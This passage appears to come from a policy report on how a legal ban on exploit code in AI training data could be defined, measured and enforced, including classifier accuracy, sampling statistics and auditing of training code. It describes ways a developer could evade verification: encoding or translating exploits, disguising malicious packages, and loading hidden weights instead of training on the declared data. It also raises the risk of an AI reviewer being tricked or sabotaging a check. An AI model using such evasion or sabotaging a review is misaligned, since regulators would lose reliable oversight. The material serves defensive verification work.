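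The next choice is the unit of text to count. If the unit is a whole document, a textbook of 300,000 tokens with one exploit of 600 tokens counts as 300,000 tokens of forbidden text, 500 times the actual amount. If the unit is a single token, the test makes no sense, because no token is an exploit by itself. If the unit is a file, the test could miss an exploit that a developer has divided into three files that work only together. German counterfeiting law suggests a better unit. BVerfG cites legal commentators who would apply that law to a program if it contains a separable module that can be used only for forgery. The draft similarly counts the passage that performs the attack, and treats files from the same software project as one text. The training record must show where each passage came from, because training software often cuts documents into pieces and joins the pieces to text from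 other documents.

The permitted amount could be zero, but a developer that collects billions of web pages would probably break such a rule by accident. A limit of one token per million would have allowed about 5.9 million tokens of exploit code in the pre-training of the smaller Olmo 3 model, or nearly 3,000 files of 2,000 tokens each. The limit also grows with the corpus, so a developer that added a trillion tokens of harmless text could include another million tokens of exploit code.

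Applying the same limit to training as a whole would cause a further problem. A developer could fine-tune this model on 5 million tokens consisting entirely of exploit code and remain below one per million, provided that it had kept exploits out of pre-training. The draft therefore sets a separate, fixed limit of 100,000 tokens for everything after pre-training. People usually choose the data for these later stages more deliberately, so they have less excuse for accidents. Let $x_i$ be 1 if passage $i$ is exploit code and 0 if it isn't, and let $\ell_i$ be its length in tokens. If the developer uses the passage $a_i$ times in pre-training and $b_i$ times afterwards, and pre-training covers $N$ tokens in total, the two conditions are:

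$$\sum_i a_i\,\ell_i\,x_i \le \frac{N}{1{,}000{,}000} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i b_i\,\ell_i\,x_i \le 100{,}000$$

Twenty exploit files of 2,000 tokens each, used twice in fine-tuning, total 80,000 tokens, so the model passes. A third use raises the total to 120,000, and the model fails. In practice, a verifier can only estimate $x_i$ for most passages, so the test needs a margin for error.

The draft also has to specify what "trained on" means. During fine-tuning, developers often calculate the loss only on the answers, but exploit code in a question still affects the gradient. In reinforcement learning, many methods update the model using failed attempts as well as successful ones. The draft therefore counts a model as trained on all text it reads or writes in producing an update. The draft applies only to general-purpose language models, because a developer may need to train a small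 classifier on exploit code to recognise and remove it.

A developer could still download a model that somebody else had trained on exploit code and train it further on only harmless data. To prevent this, the draft makes developers count the earlier training as their own. This rule has a serious drawback, because nobody could lawfully build on an openly available model unless its makers had published a full training record.

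Finally, the rule needs two dates. The first is the day it takes effect. The draft covers every weight update from that day on, even in a run that has already begun, so that developers have no reason to start long runs just before it. The second date determines which flaws count as known. The draft uses the version of a public catalogue of disclosed flaws, such as the CVE list, that is in force when each training stage begins. A developer then doesn't have to search its corpus again for every flaw disclosed during a stage, which can last weeks. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about six. However, this choice also allows exploits for undisclosed flaws, the kind the US draft of 2015 treated most strictly.

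With illustrative numbers and an illustrative date, the sentence has become:

> From 1 January 2028, no developer may update the weights of a general-purpose language model with more exploit code than one token per million in pre-training or 100,000 tokens in all later stages combined. Exploit code is any passage that uses a catalogued flaw in a product to gain access or control that the product's own access rules should prevent. A passage counts even if up to ten lines must be repaired before it works. Developers must count repetitions, text that the model reads or writes, and the earlier training of any model they build on. The version of the catalogue in force when a stage begins applies to that stage.

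### Six hard cases

The draft gives different answers from a law that, like section 202c, depends on the author's purpose.

| Case | Law based on the author's purpose | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Published demonstration of a flaw that has since been patched | Usually allowed | Counts towards the limit |
| Penetration-testing tool | Allowed | Only the parts that exploit a flaw count |
| Textbook chapter on attacks | Allowed | Only working exploits count |
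| Patch that reveals the flaw it fixes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Security exercise used in reinforcement learning | Allowed | Depends on whether the flaw is in the catalogue |
| Ordinary script that a thief later uses | Allowed | Allowed |

The law based on purpose allows nearly everything in the table, because the people who wrote it were not planning a crime. That law would mainly cover malware, and a model could still learn to write exploits from the rest. The draft covers more, including some code that is useful for defence. Researchers often publish a demonstration, or proof of concept, so that administrators can check their own systems. The draft counts it as exploit code because it still works on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

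Penetration-testing tools often combine harmless and harmful functions. Under the draft, a developer could keep the code that scans a network and writes the report, but would have to count the modules that break in. Likewise, a chapter of the textbook can explain an attack in words without affecting the total, even if a capable reader could write the exploit from the explanation.

A security patch is not itself an exploit, but a skilled programmer can sometimes work one out by comparing the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. The draft allows these patches despite that risk, because forbidding them would require developers to remove many examples of how to repair insecure software.

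The security exercise shows a defect in the draft. The model attacks a practice computer and earns a reward when it finds hidden text. If the organisers invented the flaw for the exercise, it isn't in the catalogue, and the model could practise breaking in millions of times without using any of its allowance. If they copied a catalogued flaw, fifty successful attempts of 2,000 tokens each would use up the allowance.

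A better rule for this stage would forbid any training task whose scoring program rewards a model for getting past access controls. The training record has to contain that program anyway. Lawmakers could instead combine several properties, as Shavit suggests. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing for reinforcement learning on code would then have to stay below an agreed score on a chosen test.

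In the last case, an administrator writes a script that copies a folder to another computer every night, and a thief later uses it to steal customer records. A rule against code suitable for theft would cover the script, along with much of the software that ordinary computers need. If the rule covered only code that somebody had misused, the script could become illegal after training had ended. The draft avoids both results because the script doesn't exploit a flaw.

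### Vague laws and exact tests

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have an "open texture". His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly applies to a car, but reasonable people can disagree about a toy car or roller skates. Better wording changes which cases are uncertain but can't remove them all, because lawmakers can't foresee every situation and haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention has this problem when applied to reinforcement learning. Its drafters were thinking of people who make and sell hacking tools, and had no reason in 2001 to consider a model that writes its own hacking tools.

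Courts can leave open texture unresolved until a case arises, but a test has to classify every file immediately, including files that nobody had in mind. The draft above allows unlimited practice on invented flaws, which is an exact result but probably not the one the legislature would have wanted.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues in computer science and law, points out that lawmakers often leave wording vague on purpose, because they can't agree on the details or want courts and agencies to work them out. Software needs an exact specification. If the law doesn't supply one, programmers end up making the policy decisions, although nobody elected them and the public may never see what they chose. The training ban's limit of ten repaired lines is a policy decision even though it sounds technical, because it could determine whether thousands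 of files are legal.

They separate whether an organisation followed its procedure from whether the procedure is a good one. Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can establish that the organisation applied the same announced procedure in every case. Courts, regulators and the public can review afterwards whether the procedure is a good one. For the training ban, a regulator could publish the exact test before training begins and apply the same version to every developer. If a court later found the test too narrow, the regulator could change it for future runs, and models that had already passed would still comply.

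*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) translates four GDPR principles (consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure) into logical predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of a sequence of events. The erasure predicate, for example, is false if a person asks for deletion at step $i$ and the agent discloses that person's data at any later step $j$. The system described in the paper monitors AI agents while they work and does not examine training records, but the drafting problem is similar.

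Purpose was harder to translate, so Kahani and colleagues made the company declare it in advance. In one of their examples, an online shop lists its purposes as support, sales and marketing, and assigns each tool to one purpose. The refund tool is assigned to support, and the tool that sends advertising emails to marketing. The monitor can then block an advertising email if the customer has not consented to marketing, without inferring the agent's purpose in sending it.

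The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini, the same language model that ran their agents, the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 of the violations their test had identified. Its judgements matched the test for every erasure violation but for only 71 per cent of the consent violations. The researchers attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity about when a request to a support service requires consent. The predicate was equally exact for erasure and consent, so the disagreement came from how the researchers had interpreted the law before they formalised it. In the formula for the training ban, all of that interpretation is hidden in $x_i$, because somebody must decide which passages are exploit code before the easy step of adding up the tokens.

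Declared purposes could be useful for training data too. Before a run, the developer would register each collection of security-related code and state why it needed it, such as to teach the model to repair flaws. A verifier could check whether the files fit that purpose. A collection registered for repairing flaws should contain mostly patches, so the developer would have to explain 40,000 working exploits without a single fix. Scher proposes a similar registration for AI research plans and notes that it would leave violators with fewer excuses, because either the authorities wrongly approved what the developer had openly registered, or the developer bypassed registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation.

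## Measuring a training corpus against a rule

Even if the developer's record is true and the law defines exploit code as in the draft above, the verifier still has to find out how much exploit code the corpus contains. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 38,000 years to read the smaller Olmo 3 model's 5.93 trillion pre-training tokens. The verifier can instead have software search the whole corpus, have people or AI models read a random sample, or do both.

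### Keyword lists and classifiers

Searching for a list of words takes the least effort. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for cybersecurity content in fine-tuning datasets, using 795 terms such as "SQL injection" and patterns such as the catalogue numbers of known flaws. A few general words with other meanings caused many false alarms. The team also had to leave out prompts in other languages, because an English list would have missed the relevant ones and made the share of cybersecurity content look too small. Exploit code is even harder to find this way, because a working exploit may contain only words that also appear in ordinary programs.

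Lists work better as a first stage. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing text related to biological threats from training data, used a list to clear every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which was 91.58 per cent of the pre-training documents. A classifier, a small neural network trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, could then check the rest. Filtering the corpus of roughly 550 billion tokens took about a day and a half on 80 chips. At that speed, the same chips could filter the smaller Olmo 3 model's data in about 16 days. But the classifier never checks the documents that the list clears. If the list catches 80 per cent of the forbidden files and the classifier recognises 90 per cent of those, the two together find only 72 per cent.

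With enough chips, a verifier can also run a classifier over the whole corpus. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) ran one over 24.5 billion web documents, or 17.2 trillion tokens, to collect text about cybersecurity. It flagged about 0.5 per cent of the documents. On a test set of 2,460 texts, 93.8 per cent of the texts it flagged were about cybersecurity (its precision), and it found 90.2 per cent of the cybersecurity texts (its recall). Together with its overall accuracy of 97.3 per cent, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.2 per cent of the unrelated texts. At that rate, it would have flagged more than twice as many web documents as it did, so its rate of wrong flags must have been lower there. Error rates depend on the text, so a verifier has to measure them on the corpus being checked.

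A classifier for a topic also can't separate an exploit from a news report about one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalTotal*, came closer with a tool that looks for malicious code in software projects. It first finds the places where a program does something sensitive, such as running a system command or sending data over a network. It then cuts out the code connected to each of those places, and a language model reads the extracts and judges their intent. The results varied by programming language:

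| Language | Projects tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 6,444 | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| JavaScript | 9,545 | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Go | 160 | 95.9% | 87.5% |
| Java | 150 | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| PHP | 286 | 98.5% | 90.2% |

Zhao and colleagues used the tool to scan 120,000 projects from the code-hosting site GitHub for $338 and found 564 malicious ones that nobody had reported. At the same rate, scanning all of GitHub's 518 million projects would cost about $1.5 million. The tool's false alarms included harmless programs for system administration and automated testing, which often run commands in the same way as malware. It also missed some attacks whose harmful part was in a separate script. This could happen more often in a training corpus, where files may be separated from the rest of their project.

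These figures also don't apply directly to the ban, because the draft covers well-meant demonstrations of flaws and excludes malware that exploits no flaw. A verifier would have to test its classifier on passages that the laboratory had already run.

A developer may also disguise its files. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) rewrote malicious Python packages to look different but do the same thing. The rewritten packages got past several existing detectors 87 per cent of the time. Training their own detector on rewritten packages made it 2.5 times as robust against this trick, but slightly worse at finding undisguised malware.

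### Rare files and false alarms

When forbidden files are rare, a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time can be too inaccurate to enforce a law, because most of the files it flags are allowed. Suppose a corpus has a million files and 1,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent, contain forbidden exploit code. The classifier finds 990 of these, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 allowed files, which is 9,990. Only about 9 per cent of the 10,980 flagged files are forbidden.

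In general, let $q$ be the share of files that are forbidden, $s$ the share of forbidden files that the classifier flags, and $f$ the share of allowed files that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged file is forbidden is then

$$\frac{sq}{sq + f(1-q)}$$

When forbidden files are rare, the share of flagged files that are actually forbidden depends much more on $f$ than on $s$. A classifier that found all 1,000 exploit files but still flagged 1 per cent of the others would raise that share only from 9 to 9.1 per cent. Reducing $f$ to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent.

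High precision in a published test can be misleading. Nearly half of the Python packages in Zhao and colleagues' test were malicious, and their tool wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the harmless ones. If only 0.1 per cent of the packages had been malicious, the tool's precision would have fallen from 95.7 per cent to about 2 per cent.

Montaruli and colleagues tested their detector under realistic conditions, on 91,949 packages from PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. They set it to flag about 0.1 per cent of harmless packages. Over 37 days it caught an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alarms were correct. The malicious packages it caught were about 0.1 per cent of the total, so this result is close to what the formula predicts. PyPI had dropped an earlier scanner after two years because of its false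 alarms. Two false alarms a day are easy to review, but the same error rate on Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would produce almost 10 million.

A verifier that only wants to know the total could try to subtract the false alarms. If the classifier flags a share $r$ of all files, then

$$q = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, $r$ is 1.098 per cent and the formula correctly gives 0.1 per cent. If the corpus is clean but the classifier's real false-alarm rate is 1.1 per cent instead of the assumed 1 per cent, the formula still gives about 0.1 per cent. A developer that complied would then appear to have trained on a thousand times the draft's limit of one token per million. For content this rare, a classifier can select files for closer reading but can't show whether the developer complied.

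### AI models as readers

Baker and colleagues suggest that a capable AI model could do some of this closer reading. If a second check is also right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, about 91 per cent of the files that both flag are forbidden. In practice their mistakes will overlap, since both can wrongly flag the same administrator's script.

How much the model reads at once can also affect its accuracy. In a pilot study on 250 malicious projects, Zhao and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 either whole projects or short extracts that people had picked. A quarter of the whole projects were too long for it. Among the JavaScript projects that fit, it missed 16.3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when it read the extracts. Newer models can read much longer texts, but a verifier would still need to test how well they find a few forbidden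 lines in a large project.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The researchers paid $0.27 per million tokens. At that price, a model could read all of the smaller Olmo 3 model's pre-training data for about $1.6 million. The results would still be the model's judgments, so the laboratory would have to confirm that the flagged passages work.

### Encoded, translated and synthetic data

All of these methods fail if the reader can't recognise the content. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that disguises biological sequences to hide what a model is learning. A keyword search would likewise miss encoded exploit code, because it would look like a meaningless string.

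One response comes from code-breaking. In ordinary English some letters are much more common than others, while encrypted text uses all its symbols about equally often. Entropy measures this evenness:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of characters that are symbol $i$. Text that uses 64 symbols equally often has an entropy of 6 bits per character, and ordinary English has a little over 4. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the frequencies of tokens in the corpus with those expected from the kind of data the developer declared. They also suggest measuring how well an existing model predicts the text. A high loss means the text is unlike that model's training data.

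These checks can reveal a crude disguise, but they cannot detect exploit code in its normal form, because it has much the same statistics as any other code. They can also flag innocent material. Baker and colleagues mention regional varieties of language and new kinds of synthetic data (data generated by a program or an AI model). A careful developer could also evade the checks by replacing each forbidden word with an ordinary one, which would leave the frequencies looking normal.

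A simpler way for a developer to disguise an exploit is to translate it into a less common programming language. Zhao and colleagues' tool covers only five languages. A verifier would have to measure its classifier's recall separately for every language with a significant share of the corpus, and could require extra manual checks for code in other languages.

The verifier can also ask where the data came from. In Baker and colleagues' proposal, the developer takes a random sample of its data and shows the origin of each item, for example by pointing to its position in a large public dataset, naming the company that supplied it, or handing over the program that generated it. This makes encoded data harder to use, because a page published in 2019 is unlikely to hide a message for a training run in 2028. This check does little to rule out openly readable exploits, which are common in public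 datasets.

The apparent origin of data can also be misleading. Someone could plant an encoded message on a website before a crawler collects it, or a supplier could be working with the developer. Baker and colleagues consider allowing only public datasets above a certain age, but models would then lack recent knowledge. For synthetic data, the verifier must also examine the program or model that produced it. An agreement could instead limit synthetic data, and Scher suggests checking such a limit with software that detects AI-written text, or restricting which models may generate training data.

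### How large a sample has to be

Reading a random sample avoids many of the problems with false alarms because experts can examine each item properly. The verifier should choose the sample after the developer has committed to the corpus, so that the developer can't clean up the chosen files.

If a share $q$ of the items is forbidden, the chance that one random item is allowed is $1-q$, and the chance that all $n$ items in a sample are allowed is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one forbidden item, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

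$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

The verifier needs to sample about 3,000 items for $q$ = 0.1 per cent and about 30,000 for 0.01 per cent. The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If the reader recognises only half of the forbidden items, the sample has to be twice as large.

A verifier cannot confirm from a sample that a corpus contains no forbidden documents. If 3,000 sampled documents are all clean, the verifier can conclude only that the forbidden share is probably below 0.1 per cent, and 0.1 per cent of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents is 9.7 million. If the corpus had a single forbidden document, the verifier would have to read 95 per cent of the documents, about 9.2 billion, for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Checking compliance with a law that permits no exploit code therefore requires searching the whole corpus,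 and even then the reader will miss any exploit code they don't recognise.

A verifier needs fewer samples if it knows which part of the corpus to search. Suppose that 0.01 per cent of a corpus is exploit code, and all of it comes from code-hosting sites that supply 1 per cent of the files. Exploit code then makes up 1 per cent of the files from those sites, and the verifier needs to sample only 299 of them, instead of 30,000 from the whole corpus. It would still need some samples from the rest of the corpus, because a developer that expects a search of its code files could put exploits elsewhere.

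The draft's limit of one token per million is harder to check, because finding one exploit doesn't prove a violation and the verifier has to estimate the share of tokens that belong to exploits. It can pick random token positions and read the passage around each, so an exploit's chance of being selected is proportional to its length. In 10 million positions, a corpus exactly at the limit would produce 10 hits on average. If 13 or more hits counted as a failure, a developer at twice the limit would pass about 4 per cent of the time, and one at half the limit would fail about 0.2 per cent of the time. But a developer exactly at the limit would fail about 21 per cent of the time, so a sensible developer would stay well below it.

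An AI model could read all 10 million passages, which is too many for people to read. At 1,000 tokens each, this would cost about $2,700 at the price Zhao and colleagues paid. If the model wrongly flagged one allowed passage in 100,000, the laboratory would receive about 100 false alarms along with the 10 real exploits, and could run them all. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, the laboratory would receive about 100,000 false alarms. Whether the draft is enforceable in pre-training therefore depends largely on how often the model wrongly flags ordinary text. The later stages normally use far less data, so the verifier could have a model read all of it.

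### China's numerical thresholds

China has an official test of training data with numerical pass marks. The country's current national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and appears in English translation as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It builds on TC260-003, a technical document titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and published by TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards.

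Both documents deal with "illegal and unhealthy information", which covers 29 kinds of content, from incitement to subvert state power to discrimination and invasion of privacy. Exploit code has no entry of its own, although the 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to the risk that AI could write malware. The main numbers are the same in both:

| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark |
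|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Size not specified | At most 5% harmful |
| The training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The training data, with keywords and classifiers | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 2025 standard applies the last two checks separately to text, images, audio and video. It also calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week.

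The company that offers the AI service normally does the testing. Under the 2024 document, it could test its own data or hire an outside agency. If it tested in-house, three responsible people, including its legal representative, had to sign the report. The 2025 standard is written for service providers, but regulators and outside evaluators can also use it as a reference. It moves the sample sizes and the two pass marks for the whole corpus into an annex marked "for reference", but keeps the 5 per cent limit per source in the main text. In their introduction, the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

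The manual check allows up to 160 harmful items in a sample of 4,000. A corpus with 4 per cent harmful items would pass about half of the time, one with 4.6 per cent about 4 times in 100, and one with 5 per cent about 2 times in 1,000. Passing is therefore good evidence that less than 5 per cent of the items are harmful, provided that the company draws the sample at random and judges it honestly. Because an "item" could be a comment or a whole book, the share of text that is harmful could be quite different from the share of items.

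Chance barely affects the software check, because 10 per cent of a large corpus is an enormous sample. The result depends on the classifier. A classifier that finds half of the harmful items and raises no false alarms would pass a corpus in which 4 per cent of items are harmful. One that wrongly flags 2.1 per cent of harmless items would fail a corpus with no harmful items.

The limit per source has a different weakness, because a source can be a single domain, a supplier or an entire open dataset. A company that collects a website directly has to exclude it if it is 20 per cent harmful, but the same website passes the check if it is a small part of an open dataset that is 2 per cent harmful overall.

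The 2025 standard is stricter about data whose owners have forbidden its collection. An evaluator examines 100 items from the data the company collected itself, and a single violation means failure. But by the sampling formula, a corpus in which 3 per cent of items broke this rule would still pass about 5 per cent of the time.

A test with these numbers could not enforce the draft ban on exploit code. The draft's limit is one part per million, and a pass mark of 96 per cent would allow 40,000 times that much. If a corpus were exactly at the limit, a random sample of 4,000 passages would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of including any exploit code.

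### A 5 per cent cap on coding tokens

The same kind of sampling also works for checking a cap on a common type of data. Scher gives the example of an agreement meant to prevent AI systems that could automate AI research. It might cap coding tokens at 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. To check the cap, inspectors would identify the training data and then classify it as code or non-code.

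With a true share of 5 per cent, 10,000 random token positions would normally give an estimate within 0.4 percentage points. False alarms also matter less at this share. A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on both code and other tokens would flag 5.9 per cent of the tokens, and 84 per cent of those would be code. The formula for subtracting false alarms brings the estimate back to 5 per cent. If the true false-alarm rate is 1.1 per cent but the formula uses 1 per cent, the estimate rises only to about 5.1 per cent.

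The definition of a coding token causes more trouble than the statistics. Suppose program files make up 4 per cent of a corpus and programming tutorials another 10 per cent, and 30 per cent of the tutorial text is code. Counting only program files gives 4 per cent, which complies, but adding the code in the tutorials raises the total to 7 per cent, which is over the limit. If every document containing code counts in full, the total is 14 per cent.

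Counting code inside other documents requires a classifier that can label parts of a document separately. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained low-compute classifiers to label individual tokens, though they were looking for medical content. An agreement on code would also have to specify whether to count comments, which programmers write in ordinary language inside their programs. If comments make up a fifth of the program files, leaving them out reduces the 4 per cent to 3.2 per cent. The agreement would also have to specify whether web page markup, spreadsheet formulas and configuration files count as code.

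The software that splits text into tokens can change the result. Code produces more tokens if the software counts each space at the start of a line separately than if it combines the spaces, because programmers indent many lines. A developer near the limit could choose whichever software gives the more favourable count, so the agreement should name one for everyone to use.

A developer could also describe programs step by step in plain English. A classifier would probably label these descriptions as non-code, yet a model could learn a lot about programming from them. Any definition of code broad enough to include them would also cover many mathematics textbooks.

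### Auditing the training code

A verifier can learn a lot about the code in a training corpus from a sample, because the corpus is huge and most single passages have little effect. A sample of lines from the developer's own training software would be of very little use, because that software is much smaller and one line can change the whole run. To audit it, the verifier has to understand what the complete program does.

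Some rules, such as a limit on reinforcement learning, apply directly to the training software. Auditing this software also matters for rules on data, because the software can change the data before it reaches the model. For example, a harmless-looking file could contain encoded exploits that a short function decodes during training. The verifier should therefore examine the tokens that enter the model after all such processing. Baker and colleagues warn of a more extreme trick, in which the program loads finished weights hidden in the data files instead of training the model on the declared data.

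To prevent this, they propose that developers divide their training code into fixed parts. One part runs the model on a batch and calculates the loss, another calculates the gradient, and a third updates the weights. In simplified form, every step must fit the pattern

$$W_{t+1} = W_t + u(g_1, \ldots, g_t), \qquad g_t = \nabla_W L(f_{W_t}(X_t))$$

where $X_t$ is the batch, $f_{W_t}$ the model with its current weights, $L$ the loss and $u$ the update rule. The update rule sees only gradients, so it can't copy weights from a data file. The verifier could also limit its length, for instance to 10,000 characters, to leave little room for hidden content. When repeating part of the run, the verifier would isolate the parts from each other and could calculate the gradient with its own software. Most of the remaining suspicion then falls on the part that runs the model, which can be complicated.

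Real training code mixes these parts together for speed. Baker and colleagues therefore expect that developers may have to submit two versions of their code, one that is easy to check and the one they actually used, so that the verifier can compare the results. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, would give stronger assurance, but it would restrict how developers write code and slow their work.

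An AI model could also review the code. Scher suggests that it report only findings relevant to the rules, so that human inspectors don't see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the review takes place every time, that nobody can trick the reviewing model, and that the model doesn't sabotage the check. Baker and colleagues add that verifiers could store programs securely and examine them again when better methods exist. A developer that fools today's tools could then still be caught years later.

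## Whether a rule on data achieves its purpose

A developer could pass every check described so far and still release a model that is good at breaking into computers. A ban on exploit code in training data is meant to reduce break-ins, and it helps only if it changes what models can do. Baker and colleagues treat whether a rule works as a separate question from verification. A verifier may establish that a developer used less than a certain amount of computing, or that a model scores below a certain mark, but someone still has to work out whether those limits address the danger.

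The case for keeping exploit code out of training depends on three claims:

1. A model's ability to write exploits comes from data that someone can identify.
2. A model trained without that data doesn't acquire the ability.
3. The ability doesn't return by another route.

If all three are true, a developer that complies will produce a model that can't write exploits. If the ability to write exploits also comes from ordinary code, the model will learn it from files the ban allows. If someone can cheaply restore the ability after training, the ban only makes a model that can write exploits more expensive to get.

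### Training without the forbidden data

Researchers can test whether a skill comes from particular data by training two models of the same design, one on the full corpus and one on a copy without that data. If the second model is worse at that skill and equally good at everything else, the removed data caused the difference.

*Deep Ignorance* did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did the same at the AI company Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, covered four subjects, including cybersecurity. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of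 Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed virus proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text.

| Study | Largest model | Data removed | Effect on the target skill | Effect on other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion weights | 8.42% of pre-training documents | Fell to chance on questions without answer options | No loss found |
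| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Documents a classifier scored as harmful; share not stated | 33.7% correct fell to 30.8%; chance is 25% | No significant loss |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Individual medical tokens | Fell to about chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | About 40 million tokens per subject in the main test, beside 16 billion general ones | Worse at predicting text on the subject | Little change |
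| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | All viral proteins | Correlation with measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 | Little change |

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was crude. Its strongest version used no classifier and dropped every document that the keyword list didn't clear. The team then trained slightly longer on the remaining documents, so that the filtered and unfiltered models were both trained on 550 billion tokens. Measuring the result took more care. Anyone who always picked the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test would score 46 per cent, so the team discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also tested the models without showing them the options together.

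Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their unfiltered model scored 8.7 percentage points better than chance and the filtered one 5.8, a reduction of a third, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. The classifier that did best on test documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second stage, and the model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that the test documents, which an AI model had written, were too unlike real web pages. A filter that a regulator approves might therefore have excellent test results and not reduce the skill at all.

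When Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead raised that fraction to about one thirtieth. The gap grew with model size under both methods, and Roland and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend. This is encouraging for data rules because leading models are far larger than the models in these studies.

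Small amounts of data left in a corpus can still affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had learned some basic French from English pages, a few of which quoted French sentences. OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 reports about 10 megabytes of French in a corpus of 40 gigabytes, or 250 parts per million. The draft ban's pre-training limit of one part per million is a much smaller share, but in the smaller Olmo 3 model's corpus it would allow 5.9 million tokens of exploit code, probably about twice as much text as GPT-2's 10 megabytes of French. These experiments don't settle whether the share or the absolute amount matters more.

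Most of the average loss in the protein results came from retroviruses, where the correlation fell by 0.342. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018, even though the researchers had removed every known influenza protein from the training data. In a separate test of sequence prediction, the filtered models' performance fell most on the families that the unfiltered models had predicted best.

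Only Roland and colleagues tested cybersecurity, and their experiment does not closely match a ban on exploit code. They removed research papers on security but kept a large collection of ordinary source code in the general corpus. They then measured how well the model predicted other text about security. A model could get worse at predicting security papers without getting worse at attacking a web browser.

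### Where offensive skill comes from

*Deep Ignorance* hypothesises that filtering can remove precise facts, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure, because they appear in a small share of documents. Filtering has been much less reliable against propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Writing exploits doesn't fit neatly into either category. It requires some specialised facts, but also the ability to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program uses memory, and keep trying after a failure, all of which a model can practise on ordinary software.

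The best-known evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected partners. Anthropic writes of the model's ability to attack software: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." It attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

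The improvement in developing exploits was large. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes three tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch for one flaw, and must produce a working exploit. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 for 21 of 41 flaws. In ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws in several widely used programs, it exploited the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The third test used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 attacks became public after the models' knowledge cut-off, and Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every contract.

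In one V8 case, the model used a technique that Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Lee said there was no public information about the technique, so the model can't have copied it from a file, though other exploits for the same flaw were public.

This evidence doesn't rule out that exploit code contributed. Anthropic says it didn't train for the skill, but the corpus could still have contained exploits. Training data that covers a large part of the web probably includes thousands of them, along with articles explaining how they work. To settle the question, researchers could train two models on the same ordinary code, adding exploits for only one, and run both on a test like ExploitBench. This would be very expensive at the scale of a leading model, and a small model would fail the test either way.

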